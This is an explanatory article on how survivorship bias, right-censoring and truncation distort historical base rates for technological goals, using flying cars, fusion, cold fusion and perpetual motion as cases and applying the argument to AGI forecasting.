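# Survivorship bias and right-censoring in base rates of technological achievement

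## What is a base rate for technological achievement?

A base rate for technological achievement is a historical figure for how often people reach an ambitious technical goal or how long they take to reach it. Forecasters use such figures to judge projects still under way, from fusion power to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their examples are usually famous successes such as powered flight, the atom bomb or the moon landing, because successes are easy to find and date. Goals that nobody has reached, or that everybody gave up on, are much harder to find. Leaving them out causes survivorship bias, which makes forecasters overestimate how quickly and how often people reach such goals. Including them raises a separate problem, because unmet goals have no completion date. Statisticians call such unfinished durations right-censored, and most of the methods for handling them come from medicine.

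In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of a base rate in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls that match a fluke and does not offer it as evidence, which is fair, since Fox was answering from memory about teams he happened to know.

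Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's approach the inside view, a forecast from the details of the project itself, such as its plan and its progress so far. Fox supplied an outside view, a forecast from how similar projects turned out. The set of similar projects is the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. The team needed both parts of Fox's answer. If Kahneman had asked only how long the successful teams took, he would have heard "seven to ten years" without learning that two teams in five never finished.

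### How a goal becomes a data point

A researcher who wants to do for technologies what Fox did for textbook teams has to record each goal in a comparable form. Each record needs a statement of the goal, a start date, a rule for what counts as success, and either the time it took to succeed or a note that it hasn't happened yet. Medical statisticians keep similar records for patients, and Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, ask that every study state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. The event in medicine is often death, but for technologies it is success, so "survival" means that the goal is still unmet.

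The choice of start date can change how long an achievement appears to have taken. Powered flight took about fifteen years if counted from the late 1880s, the earliest feasible date according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), but about four centuries if counted from Leonardo da Vinci's drawings. The definition of success can matter just as much. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration and puts deployment on separate time scales.

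The table below lists five imaginary goals, with invented dates chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Observation stops at the end of 2020.

| Goal | Start | Outcome by the end of 2020 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1900 | Success in 1910 | 10 years |
| B | 1920 | Success in 1940 | 20 years |
| C | 1950 | Success in 1980 | 30 years |
| D | 1940 | Not yet | More than 80 years |
| E | 1960 | Not yet | More than 60 years |

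Real histories do not have such clear dates. Researchers dated the origins of ten ambitious technologies, including fusion reactors and quantum computing, and their *Overview* states that this step "requires the most subjective judgement".

### Survival function, half-life and hazard rate

The survival function is the share of goals still unmet a given number of years after people set them. For these five goals, it starts at 100 percent and falls to 80 percent at ten years, when goal A was met, then to 60 percent at twenty years and 40 percent at thirty. It stays at 40 percent up to the sixtieth year. Simple counting fails beyond that because nobody has observed goal E for longer. It would have failed sooner if the table had included a more recent goal, such as one set in 2015, which nobody could yet classify as met or unmet at twenty years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles such cases by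 using finished and unfinished durations together to estimate the survival function.

The half-life, which medical papers call the median survival time, is the time at which the survival function falls to half or below. In the table it is thirty years, when the share of unmet goals drops from 60 to 40 percent. Clark and colleagues explain that medical researchers seldom use the mean because many events happen early and a few happen very late. Another advantage for technologies is that a researcher can calculate the half-life, but not the mean, while two of the five goals are still unmet.

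The hazard rate is the chance per year that people reach a goal they have not yet reached. A rough estimate is the number of successes divided by the total years of trying. The five goals add up to 10 + 20 + 30 + 80 + 60 = 200 years, with three successes, so the estimate is 3/200, or 1.5 percent a year. Assuming the hazard rate is the same every year, the share of goals still unmet after *t* years is 0.985 to the power *t*, and the half-life is about 46 years.

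That is well above the thirty years in the table. The gap comes from assuming a constant hazard rate, which spreads successes over the whole period, whereas all three successes fall within the first thirty years of effort and none follow for decades. Clark and colleagues associate a constant hazard rate with healthy people, a rising one with leukaemia patients and a falling one with patients recovering from surgery. The hazard rate for technology could follow any of these patterns. Better tools might raise it over the decades, but the easy goals on any list are achieved early, so the rate across the list will tend to fall even if the rate for each goal stays constant.

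### Missing goals and unfinished goals

A historian listing the century's great achievements in 2020 would include goals A, B and C but omit D and E, because nobody has achieved them. The listed goals took 20 years on average, and their hazard rate is three successes in 60 years of trying, or 5 percent, more than three times the rate for all five goals. This is survivorship bias, the error that arises when cases enter a list because they succeeded. Checking the dates on the list would not reveal the error, because they are all correct.

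Suppose the historian now learns about D and E and adds them. This removes the survivorship bias from the list, but D and E are right-censored. Only their minimum durations, 80 and 60 years, are known, because observation stopped before either goal was achieved. ("Right" refers to a timeline, where the missing end lies to the right of the last observation.) Treating 80 and 60 as finished durations gives an average of 40 years, which is too low because both goals will take longer than their recorded times, if anyone achieves them at all. Dropping D and E returns the average to 20. The documentation for the statistics package SAS warns against ignoring censored cases because the longest-lasting cases are generally the most likely to be censored, and D and E are the two longest in the table.

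The historian knows that people tried to achieve D and E for a combined 140 years without success. A sounder treatment includes those years, as the rate of 1.5 percent a year does. If the hazard rate is constant, that rate implies an average duration of about 67 years, compared with 20 for the successes alone.

Survivorship bias concerns which goals are on the list, while right-censoring concerns how to treat a listed goal whose outcome is still unknown when the record ends. Censoring is not an error in itself, because any record that ends while goals are still being pursued will contain some censored cases.

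The historian's first list is what epidemiologists call right-truncated data, because it includes only goals achieved by the time it was compiled. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 patients who had died by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that group only if they died in less than 16 days. For symptoms that began on 31 March, the limit was 5 days. The average time to death in such a sample underestimates the true average, and it is shortest for the most recent patients. Similarly, a list of inventions compiled in 2020 can include a goal set in 1990 only if it was achieved within thirty years, while older goals could have taken longer. Technology may therefore seem to be speeding up even if its pace hasn't changed.

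Seaman and colleagues also explain why statistical adjustment cannot fully correct such a sample. If some cases last longer than the period the data cover, researchers cannot determine from the finished cases alone what share of all cases those long ones make up, unless they assume a particular mathematical form for the distribution of durations. For technology, this means that studying only the goals people met will not show how many they failed to meet, so researchers also have to look for the failures.

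Left truncation is the omission of cases that ended before they could enter the list. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes this in medicine, where researchers never observe patients who have the event before follow-up begins. Similarly, a technical goal that engineers met within a year of thinking of it may never become famous as a goal. Leaving such goals out makes technological progress look slower than it was, whereas survivorship bias has the opposite effect.

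### Three kinds of omitted goal

A list of successes leaves out three kinds of unmet goals: those that people still pursue, those that people abandoned, and those that are impossible. Each kind needs different treatment.

A goal that people are still pursuing, such as building a fusion power plant, is a clear case of right-censoring. Success may still come, and each year without it adds to the years of trying.

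An abandoned goal is one on which work stopped, perhaps because the money ran out or another invention made the goal pointless. Fox's 40 percent were teams that abandoned their goals. Statisticians call abandonment a competing risk, an outcome that prevents the event under study. The usual methods for censored data assume, as Clark and colleagues stress, that the cases that drop out had the same prospects as the cases that stay. People tend to drop projects that are going badly, so recording an abandoned goal as "not yet" often violates this assumption.

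Some goals, such as building a perpetual motion machine, can never be met. The share of these goals in a reference class is called the cure fraction, a term from medicine, where the event being tracked is relapse and cured patients never have one. Until someone proves a goal impossible, its record looks exactly like that of a very hard goal.

The five rows of the table fit both readings of D and E, but the two readings lead to very different forecasts. If D and E are merely hard, a new goal has about a 1.5 percent chance of success each year for as long as people keep trying. If they are impossible, a new goal has about a 60 percent chance of success within thirty years and almost none afterwards. A goal that is already seventy years old would have reasonable prospects in the first case and almost none in the second.

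### Why forecasters want such a rate for AGI

AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence. AGI's row in the table would show a start date of 1956 and, at the end of 2026, seventy years of trying.

Whether the outcome column should still read "not yet" depends on the success rule. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI”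 is imminent*, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. OpenAI's results for Astra, which the AGI Society collected, range from 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4 percent on a test called AutomationBench. These results are too uneven to meet the definition above, which requires "virtually any cognitive task", so under that rule the entry stays at "not yet".

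Forecasting AGI from the details of AI, such as how much computation it would need, which problems remain and how good current systems are, requires judgements about something nobody has built. Kahneman's colleagues were badly wrong even about a textbook. Forecasters therefore want a prior, which is the probability a person assigns before examining a particular body of evidence and then revises in light of it. Kahneman gives the example of guessing the height of a woman who lives in New York City. The sensible first guess is the average for women in the city, which serves as the prior. Evidence that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team should raise the guess.

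In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told each year only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. This person would have to rely heavily on how long other ambitious goals took, and would set the prior for AGI too high if they considered only flight, the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Davidson's own examples of what science can do in a few decades include all three, and he concedes in the summary published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that "there is clearly a selection bias in this list".

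## Which goals do lists of successes leave out?

Flying cars, fusion power, cold fusion and perpetual motion have all attracted serious effort, but lists that include the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the moon landing usually leave them out. A data set should record each of the four differently. Engineers built working flying cars, but hardly anyone used them. Physicists are still trying to build a fusion power plant. Most researchers gave up on cold fusion within about two years, and the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion.

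### Flying cars

In 1917 the American aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss exhibited the Autoplane, a car with detachable wings that managed only short hops. Waldo Waterman's 1937 Arrowbile, a two-seater, could fly, then detach its wings and drive on the road. US regulators certified Robert Fulton's Airphibian in 1950 and Moulton Taylor's Aerocar in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could bring in 500 orders, but he got about half that many, and only six Aerocars were ever built.

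For most of the century, the people trying to build flying cars were individual inventors with little money. Investors have since put billions of dollars into electric air taxis (eVTOLs), small aircraft that take off and land vertically. An air taxi cannot drive on a road and its passengers do not own it, so it would fulfil only part of the old ambition.

The Chinese company EHang has come closest to offering a public service. Its pilotless EH216-S holds all four certificates that China's aviation regulator issues for such flights, but it still lacks permission to sell tickets to the public. According to 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, regulators became more cautious after a serious accident in late June involving a crewed light aircraft unconnected to EHang, and approval for Hefei was delayed. EHang then withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for the year.

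For now the Hefei aircraft mainly carry invited customers and journalists on sightseeing trips that end where they began, according to 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026). That August report put the total for Hefei and Guangzhou together at more than 3,000 flights. A month later, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) quoted an EHang executive's figure of over 5,000 for Hefei alone. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and both come from the operators.

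Joby Aviation had planned to carry passengers in the United States before the end of 2026 under a government pilot programme. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby and its rival Archer now aim for 2027, and that Joby has given no date for its type certificate, the approval that routine commercial service requires. Dubai has certified the landing sites at both ends of its first route, and the site operator's infrastructure director told Browning (2026), in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, that staff are trained. Joby's aircraft still needs approval. *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) reports that the city's transport authority plans to start with two aircraft in the first half of 2027.

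A data set should record a success after 20 years, from 1917 to 1937, if the goal is to build a flying car, but "not yet" after 109 years if the goal is for the public to use flying cars. Air taxis might meet the second goal in 2027, if the compiler counts vehicles that don't drive on roads.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as the sun does. In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a physicist working for him, Ronald Richter, had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had not, but the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer began thinking about how to do it after hearing the news, and within months the US government was funding his work at Princeton. British and Soviet physicists had already started, so 1951 is, if anything, a late date for the start of fusion research. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi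 Bhabha predicted that someone would learn to control fusion within two decades.

No experiment produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its target until December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment still used far more energy than it produced.

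Nearly four years later, it was still the only machine to have passed that mark, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own SPARC machine to be next. The company has an interest in that forecast, but the same interest makes its admission that no one else has passed the mark, itself included, more credible.

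Funding for fusion is no longer scarce. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) puts its total funding at $4 billion after a new $1 billion round. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), the round was the industry's largest since the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021. Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes investors' interest in a technology "forever mocked as '30 years away'" to the AI boom's demand for electricity.

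Power plants are further off. In 2024 the company chose a site in Virginia for its first, ARC, which it aimed to run in the early 2030s. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) describes five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics that the company had published by June 2026. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France that will never generate electricity, was due to start up in 2016. Its managers' 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034 and operation with full fusion fuel in 2039.

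The entry for a fusion power plant shows a start in 1951 and "not yet" after 75 years. In 1976, US government planners compared several levels of spending and judged that a demonstration plant might never be built at the lowest level. American funding, adjusted for inflation, later fell below that level. A hazard rate per calendar year gives those years of low funding the same weight as 2026, so a careful compiler would record spending next to the dates.

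### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby.

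Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the cold fusion experiment and mostly failed. In November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against a dedicated research programme. Utah had put $5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991. Japan's trade ministry kept a programme going until the late 1990s.

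Google funded the most thorough later test, spending about $10 million from 2015 on a team of some thirty researchers at several institutions. They loaded palladium with deuterium, heated metal powders in hydrogen while measuring the heat given off, and bombarded metals with deuterium from a plasma. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (Berlinguette, Chiang, Munday and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported no sign of the 1989 effect. The team also found it very hard to pack in as much deuterium as the original claim was supposed to need, so the result falls short of a flat refutation, and they argued that such metals deserved more study.

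Some researchers took up that suggestion. A NASA group reported in 2020 that it had set off fusion in deuterium-loaded erbium with high-energy X-rays. In 2023 the US energy research agency ARPA-E gave $10 million to eight teams to determine whether reactions of this kind could ever be useful. In work published in *Nature* in 2025, Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia fired deuterium into palladium and raised the fusion rate by about 15 percent by using an electric current to force in more deuterium. The group detected the fusion by its neutrons and did not claim surplus heat. The apparatus consumed far more energy than it produced, and most of the fusion came from ordinary high-speed collisions.

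The chemists' goal of getting useful heat from a simple cell dates from 1989, and most of the field had abandoned it by 1991. The compiler should write "abandoned", give the date, and add that a small effort persists. A bare "not yet" after 37 years would suggest that people had worked hard on the problem throughout, making cold fusion look like stronger evidence about slow technologies than it is. The reason for abandonment also matters. Too few people wanted to buy Taylor's Aerocar, whereas cold fusion's supporters could not show that there was an effect to develop.

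### Perpetual motion

Around 1150, the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that was meant to turn forever, driven by mercury shifting inside its spokes. European versions followed in the next century, and inventors kept trying to build perpetual motion machines for hundreds of years. No figure exists for the total effort, but it was large enough that the French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine such machines, remarking that the pursuit had ruined families.

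The academy was acting on long experience. Physicists explained why such machines fail in the 1840s and early 1850s, when they established that energy cannot come from nothing and that an engine cannot turn heat wholly into work without some other change. Together these laws rule out any machine that would do useful work for ever without a supply of energy. The US patent office does not normally ask inventors for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion.

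A list of goals should mark perpetual motion as "impossible" and note that people learned this about 700 years after the earliest known attempt. Marking it "not yet" after almost nine centuries would be badly wrong. A compiler working in 1750 could not have written the correct entry, although the goal was already about 600 years old. Today's lists may contain goals of the same sort, and how the statistics should treat impossible goals depends on whether they do.

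### How the success rule changes the count

The table sets a looser definition of success against a stricter one for each goal.

| Goal | Start | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying car | 1917 | One that flies and drives: met in 1937 | Widespread use: not yet |
| Fusion power | 1951 | More energy out than reaches the fuel: met in 2022 | Electricity from a plant: not yet |
| Cold fusion | 1989 | Repeatable surplus heat: not shown, largely abandoned by 1991 | Useful power: largely abandoned by 1991 |
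| Perpetual motion | About 1150 | Impossible | Impossible |

The choice of rule can change the estimated hazard rate a lot. This example uses the dates in the table and assumes for simplicity that people are still pursuing cold fusion. It leaves out perpetual motion, since no amount of trying could have succeeded. Under the looser rule there are two successes in 20 + 71 + 37 = 128 years of trying, or about 1.6 percent a year. Under the stricter rule there are none in 109 + 75 + 37 = 221 years. Three goals are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the history is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule.

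Rules between these two are just as defensible. If a flying car means any regular city service by an aircraft that can land on a roof, New York Airways met the goal with helicopters in the 1950s, then went out of business in 1979. Commercial aviation also had a shaky start. The first scheduled airline opened between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida on 1 January 1914 and carried more than 1,200 passengers before its contract with the city ran out three months later, according to AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026). Joby's air taxi and an electric aeroplane from Beta Technologies flew the same route in October 2026. The 1914 airline would count as a success in a list of firsts but as a failure in a list of companies.

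Lists of successes tend to use a looser definition of success without anyone choosing it. Histories of flight usually start with the Wright brothers' short powered flights in 1903, which are comparable to Waterman's Arrowbile, an early flying car, and far from an airline. A forecaster who then judges flying cars by whether people commute in them will count them as a failure under a harder test than the aeroplane had to pass. The comparison needs the same kind of rule for both.

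### Sempere's survey of technology timelines

In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote short histories of finished and unfinished technologies that might hold lessons for AGI. He sorted them by maturity after choosing them. The mature group, already in mass production or distribution, included weather forecasting, mobile phones, machine translation and contact lenses. The emerging group, which had made some progress but had no mainstream use, included virtual reality, solar sails, self-driving cars and text generation. A third group, which included flying cars, teleportation and space colonies, existed only in fiction or as small demonstrations.

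Sempere used the cases to picture how AGI might go. It might resemble contact lenses, which improved for a century with no single moment when they became good. It might resemble speech recognition, which also improved steadily but seemed to arrive suddenly once it went from laughably bad to usable. Or it might come out of a secret project far ahead of anything the public had seen, as the iPhone and the atomic bomb did. He also allowed that AGI might be like flying cars, possible in principle but never in practice, or like perpetual motion, which turned out to be impossible.

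The flying car is a better warning about AGI than the perpetual motion machine. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, whereas human brains show that a physical object can do the cognitive tasks in the definition of AGI. Anyone trying to prove that software can never do them would have to explain what brains have that computers must lack. Builders of flying cars solved the engineering problem by the 1950s, but cost, noise, regulation and customers' preference for a car and an airline ticket kept the vehicles from catching on. AGI could fail in a similar way, because the definition given earlier requires it to cost no more than a human. Software that could do every task at ten times the price would not qualify.

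Sempere claimed no method for choosing his cases and drew no sweeping conclusions, and his list cannot be used to estimate a base rate. He classed text generation as not yet in mainstream use, citing the 2019 language model GPT-2 as impressive but imperfect, but within a few years text generators were in everyday use. Anyone who had counted every unfinished goal on his list as a failure would soon have been wrong about that one.

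He also had trouble with dates. He took 1888 as the start of contact lenses, when the first glass lenses were placed in human eyes, although Leonardo da Vinci had toyed with the idea in 1508. He could not find a year in which either contact lenses or weather forecasts had succeeded. A table that requires a date of success may leave out goals that people achieved gradually, only because they lack a clear date.

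### Why failures are hard to find

Sempere's survey has this problem on a small scale, giving dated chronologies for its mature technologies but only a few lines for most of the unfinished ones. Anyone building a larger data set would notice the same imbalance, since more has been written about technologies that worked.

This is partly because failures leave fewer records. A successful product has users, manuals, competitors and anniversaries. A project that fails inside a company may leave only internal files, which the company has little reason to keep or publish. Google's cold fusion programme had run for about four years when the team made it public by publishing a negative result. If Google had closed it without publishing, it would probably be missing from historians' lists.

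Goals also change their names. After 1989 "cold fusion" became an embarrassment, and researchers who carried on preferred "low-energy nuclear reactions". Flying cars became "urban air mobility" and then "advanced air mobility". A search for the old name would therefore make the goal seem abandoned at about the time funding arrived. Other goals merge into a neighbouring field and succeed there. The American telephone company AT&T launched a video telephone, the Picturephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 and withdrew it within a few years for lack of customers. Video calls became common decades later, over computer networks. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, in *Picturephone and the Information Age* (2003), argued against treating the device as a dead end, because the work on it fed into later ideas about what a network could carry. A list that records the Picturephone only as a failed product would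 miss the slow success of its goal, which was to let callers see each other.

Failures also seldom have a clear date. A success can be dated by a first flight or a first sale, but people often abandon a project by gradually ceasing to work on it. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls EHang's situation in China an "indefinite regulatory stall". If EHang never gets its permission, a historian will have to choose the year in which the stall became a failure, without an announcement to go by.

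Historians of technology have criticized their field's neglect of failure for decades. For *Technology's Storytellers* (1985), John Staudenmaier reviewed two decades of articles in *Technology and Culture*, the field's main journal, and listed failed technologies among the subjects they had neglected. In 1984, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that scholars should explain successful and failed designs in the same terms, instead of assuming that the winner won because it worked. Hans-Joachim Braun edited a set of papers on failed innovations for *Social Studies of Science* in 1992. David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) objects that histories of technology follow a few inventions from their first appearance and say little about the far larger number that failed.

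These scholars have produced some excellent case studies. The best known is Bruno Latour's *Aramis*, about a Paris project that ran from about 1970 to 1987 to build small driverless cars that would travel in trains without touching one another. Latour could reconstruct the project in detail because the public bodies involved kept files and the Paris transport authority wanted to know what had gone wrong. In 1861 Henry Dircks, an engineer who thought perpetual motion was a delusion, published a long catalogue of attempts to achieve it, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. But scholars usually write a case study because the failure was interesting, and Dircks's catalogue covers a single hopeless goal, so it contains no successes to compare with the failures.

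Graeme Gooday, another historian, argues in a 1998 article on "failure" in the history of technology that failure is a judgement particular people make at a particular time, not a property of the machine. Waterman, his investors and a modern forecaster could disagree about whether the Arrowbile failed. The practical answer for a data set is to write down the success rule before looking at the outcomes, and to accept that a different rule would give a different list.

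Adding failures to a list of successes from memory introduces another bias, because the failures that come to mind are the spectacular ones. Cold fusion had a press conference and perpetual motion attracted cranks for centuries, while thousands of modest goals that engineers dropped after a year or two left almost no record. Adding only the famous failures therefore makes abandoned goals look longer-lived and more outlandish than they usually were. Choosing cases because they failed is also no better as a sampling method than choosing them because they succeeded. The four goals described here were chosen because they failed, so they can illustrate the entries a data set needs, but averaging them with flight and the moon landing would not give a valid base rate.

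## How far do the missing goals distort the average?

An average taken only from successes is shorter than the true average, and the size of the gap depends largely on how long people have had to meet the goals. The gap is easiest to calculate when people set all the goals in the same year and every goal has the same constant hazard rate, *h*. Such goals take 1/*h* years on average, so a hazard rate of 1 percent a year means an average of 100 years. The hazard rates in the worked examples, including this one, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

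### Goals set in the same year

*T* years after people set the goals, the share still unmet is e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. After 65 years at 1 percent a year, 52 percent of the goals are still unmet and 48 percent have been met.

The average duration of those successes, *m*, follows from the average for all the goals, which has to come to 100 years in the end. With a constant hazard rate, a goal that has gone unmet for 65 years has the same prospects as a new one. It will therefore take another 100 years on average, or 165 in all. The overall average combines the two groups:

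1/*h* = (share met) × *m* + (share unmet) × (*T* + 1/*h*)

With the numbers filled in, this becomes 100 = 0.478*m* + 0.522 × 165. The unmet goals account for 86.1 of the 100 years, which leaves 13.9 for the successes. Dividing 13.9 by 0.478 gives 29 years. The general formula comes from writing e^(−*hT*) for the share unmet and rearranging:

*m* = 1/*h* − *T*/(e^(*hT*) − 1)

The table applies it to goals of different difficulty, all set 65 years ago.

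| True average duration | Share met after 65 years | Average duration of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 89% | 22 years |
| 100 years | 48% | 29 years |
| 300 years | 19% | 31 years |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 32 years |

The true average time to reach a goal rises more than thirtyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the average among successes rises only from 22 to 32 years. When goals are hard, the few successes are spread almost evenly across the 65 years, so their average is just below the midpoint of 32.5. A historian who finds that great achievements took about 30 years may therefore have learned little more than the length of the period studied. The share of goals met is far more informative, but it can't be calculated from a list of successes alone.

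The same difficulty arises with real data. Seaman and colleagues applied several corrections to a sample of 304 people in Britain who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, on average 7.1 days after their first symptoms. With one family of curves, the corrected average ranged from 19 to 36 days, depending on the method. Across all methods and curves, the estimated share of fatal cases lasting more than 30 days ranged from 21 to 88 percent, compared with 2 percent in the sample. Two families of curves that looked similar over the first month gave very different estimates for later deaths.

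### A growing number of goals

People set new goals all the time, and probably more of them now than a century ago. Suppose that the number set each year has long been growing at a steady rate, *g*. A goal that people meet this year after *t* years of trying dates from *t* years ago, when they were setting fewer goals than now by a factor of e^(−*gt*). A share e^(−*ht*) of those goals then stayed unmet for *t* years. Multiplying the two factors gives the relative number of this year's successes that took *t* years:

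e^(−*gt*) × e^(−*ht*) = e^(−(*h* + *g*)*t*)

A constant hazard rate of *h* + *g* would produce the same pattern, so recorded successes take 1/(*h* + *g*) years on average. With *h* at 1 percent and *g* at 3 percent, the average is 25 years instead of 100. A forecaster who used only the successes would infer a hazard rate of 4 percent, three quarters of which would come from growth in the number of goals.

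The reason is that most goals are recent, and only the quick ones among those have had time to be achieved. At 3 percent growth, the number of goals set each year doubles about every 23 years, so half of all goals ever set are less than 23 years old. If the compiler followed a fixed group of goals to the end, successes after 10 years would outnumber successes after 100 years by about 2.5 to 1. Among this year's successes, the ratio is about 37 to 1, because people set fifteen times as many goals ten years ago as a hundred years ago.

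*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) describes the same effect in disease outbreaks. Investigators often start from a newly infected person and trace back to whoever infected them. In a growing outbreak, most possible infectors caught the disease recently, so the traced intervals are too short. The distribution of traced intervals is the true distribution with the frequency of each interval multiplied by e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the growth rate of the outbreak and *t* is the length of the interval, then rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

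Their rule works for any pattern of durations, so it can show how much the distortion depends on a constant hazard rate. Suppose the true average is still 100 years and the number of goals still grows at 3 percent. If every goal has to pass through four successive stages, each with a constant hazard rate and an average of 25 years, few goals finish early and recorded successes average 57 years. If half the goals are easy, taking 10 years on average, and half are hard, taking 190, most recorded successes are easy goals and the recorded average is 11 years. Ambitious goals vary widely in difficulty, so the distortion on a mixed list could well be worse than fourfold.

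Epidemiologists usually deal with smaller errors. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of COVID-19's incubation period in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. They also cite simulations in which the average delay was underestimated by up to half when an epidemic grew fast and delays were long. In the example with 3 percent growth, the average is underestimated by three quarters, because the true average of 100 years is much longer than the 23 years in which the number of goals doubles.

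The error reverses when case numbers are falling. Charniga and colleagues explain that recent cases are then underrepresented and the average comes out too long. Something similar could happen in a field that has gone out of fashion, where few people set new goals and most of this year's successes complete old ones.

Charniga and colleagues also advise against correcting for both truncation and growth early in an outbreak, since doing so can overshoot. Using both formulas above carries the same risk. One starts from the year people set the goals and the other from the year they met them, but both account for the same missing slow goals. A forecaster should use only the one that fits how the list was made.

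### Goals that became famous late

A list can also miss quick successes. Suppose a goal joins the list only after it has gone unmet for 30 years, perhaps because people then write about it as a long-standing challenge. With a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a goal still unmet after 30 years will take another 100 years on average. The listed goals therefore average 130 years, even if the compiler follows every one to the end.

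*Group lasso priors for Bayesian accelerated failure time models* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to divide the frequency of each duration by the chance of lasting until entry. Here that chance is 74 percent, and the division shifts the whole distribution 30 years to the right. The other 26 percent of goals succeeded within 30 years and never joined the list. By the formula for goals set in the same year, they took 14 years on average. Weighting each group's average by its share, 0.26 × 14 + 0.74 × 130, gives the true average of 100.

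In practice, goals don't all enter the record at 30 years, but the error does not depend on a fixed entry date. When people or goals can enter a record at any time before they finish, those with longer durations are more likely to get in, as *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) points out. If historians had a 2 percent chance each year of noticing an unmet goal, the goals they noticed before completion would enter the record after 33 years on average and take an average of 133 years to achieve.

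For example, one study found that Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But the winners had to live long enough to win, while the other actors faced no such requirement. A reanalysis described in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* allowed for this and found no significant difference. Whether winners live longer is still unsettled, because a later study, *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, followed more than two thousand performers and again found that they did. The objection to the original comparison still holds, and it applies equally to goals that had to stay unmet long enough to become famous.

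### Counting from the date of entry

The remedy for left truncation is to count a goal's years at risk only from the date it was added to the list. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) describes this rule for people who join a large health study at different ages. At any given age, the calculation counts as at risk only those who have already joined and have neither left nor fallen ill.

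The five imaginary goals in the first section show the effect. Suppose a goal had to go unmet for 15 years to get on the list. Goal A, met after 10 years, would be left out. The other four goals have 20 + 30 + 80 + 60 = 190 years of trying between them and two successes, or about 1.1 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent for all five. Counting each goal only from its fifteenth year leaves 5 + 15 + 65 + 45 = 130 years, and two successes in 130 years is again about 1.5 percent a year. The match is this close partly by luck, but the correction will tend to raise the average in this way whenever the hazard rate is constant.

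*Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (2021) tested the method on simulated patients, comparing each estimate of a treatment's effect with the estimate from the complete data. Ignoring late entry caused severe bias, and counting patients only from the time they entered removed it.

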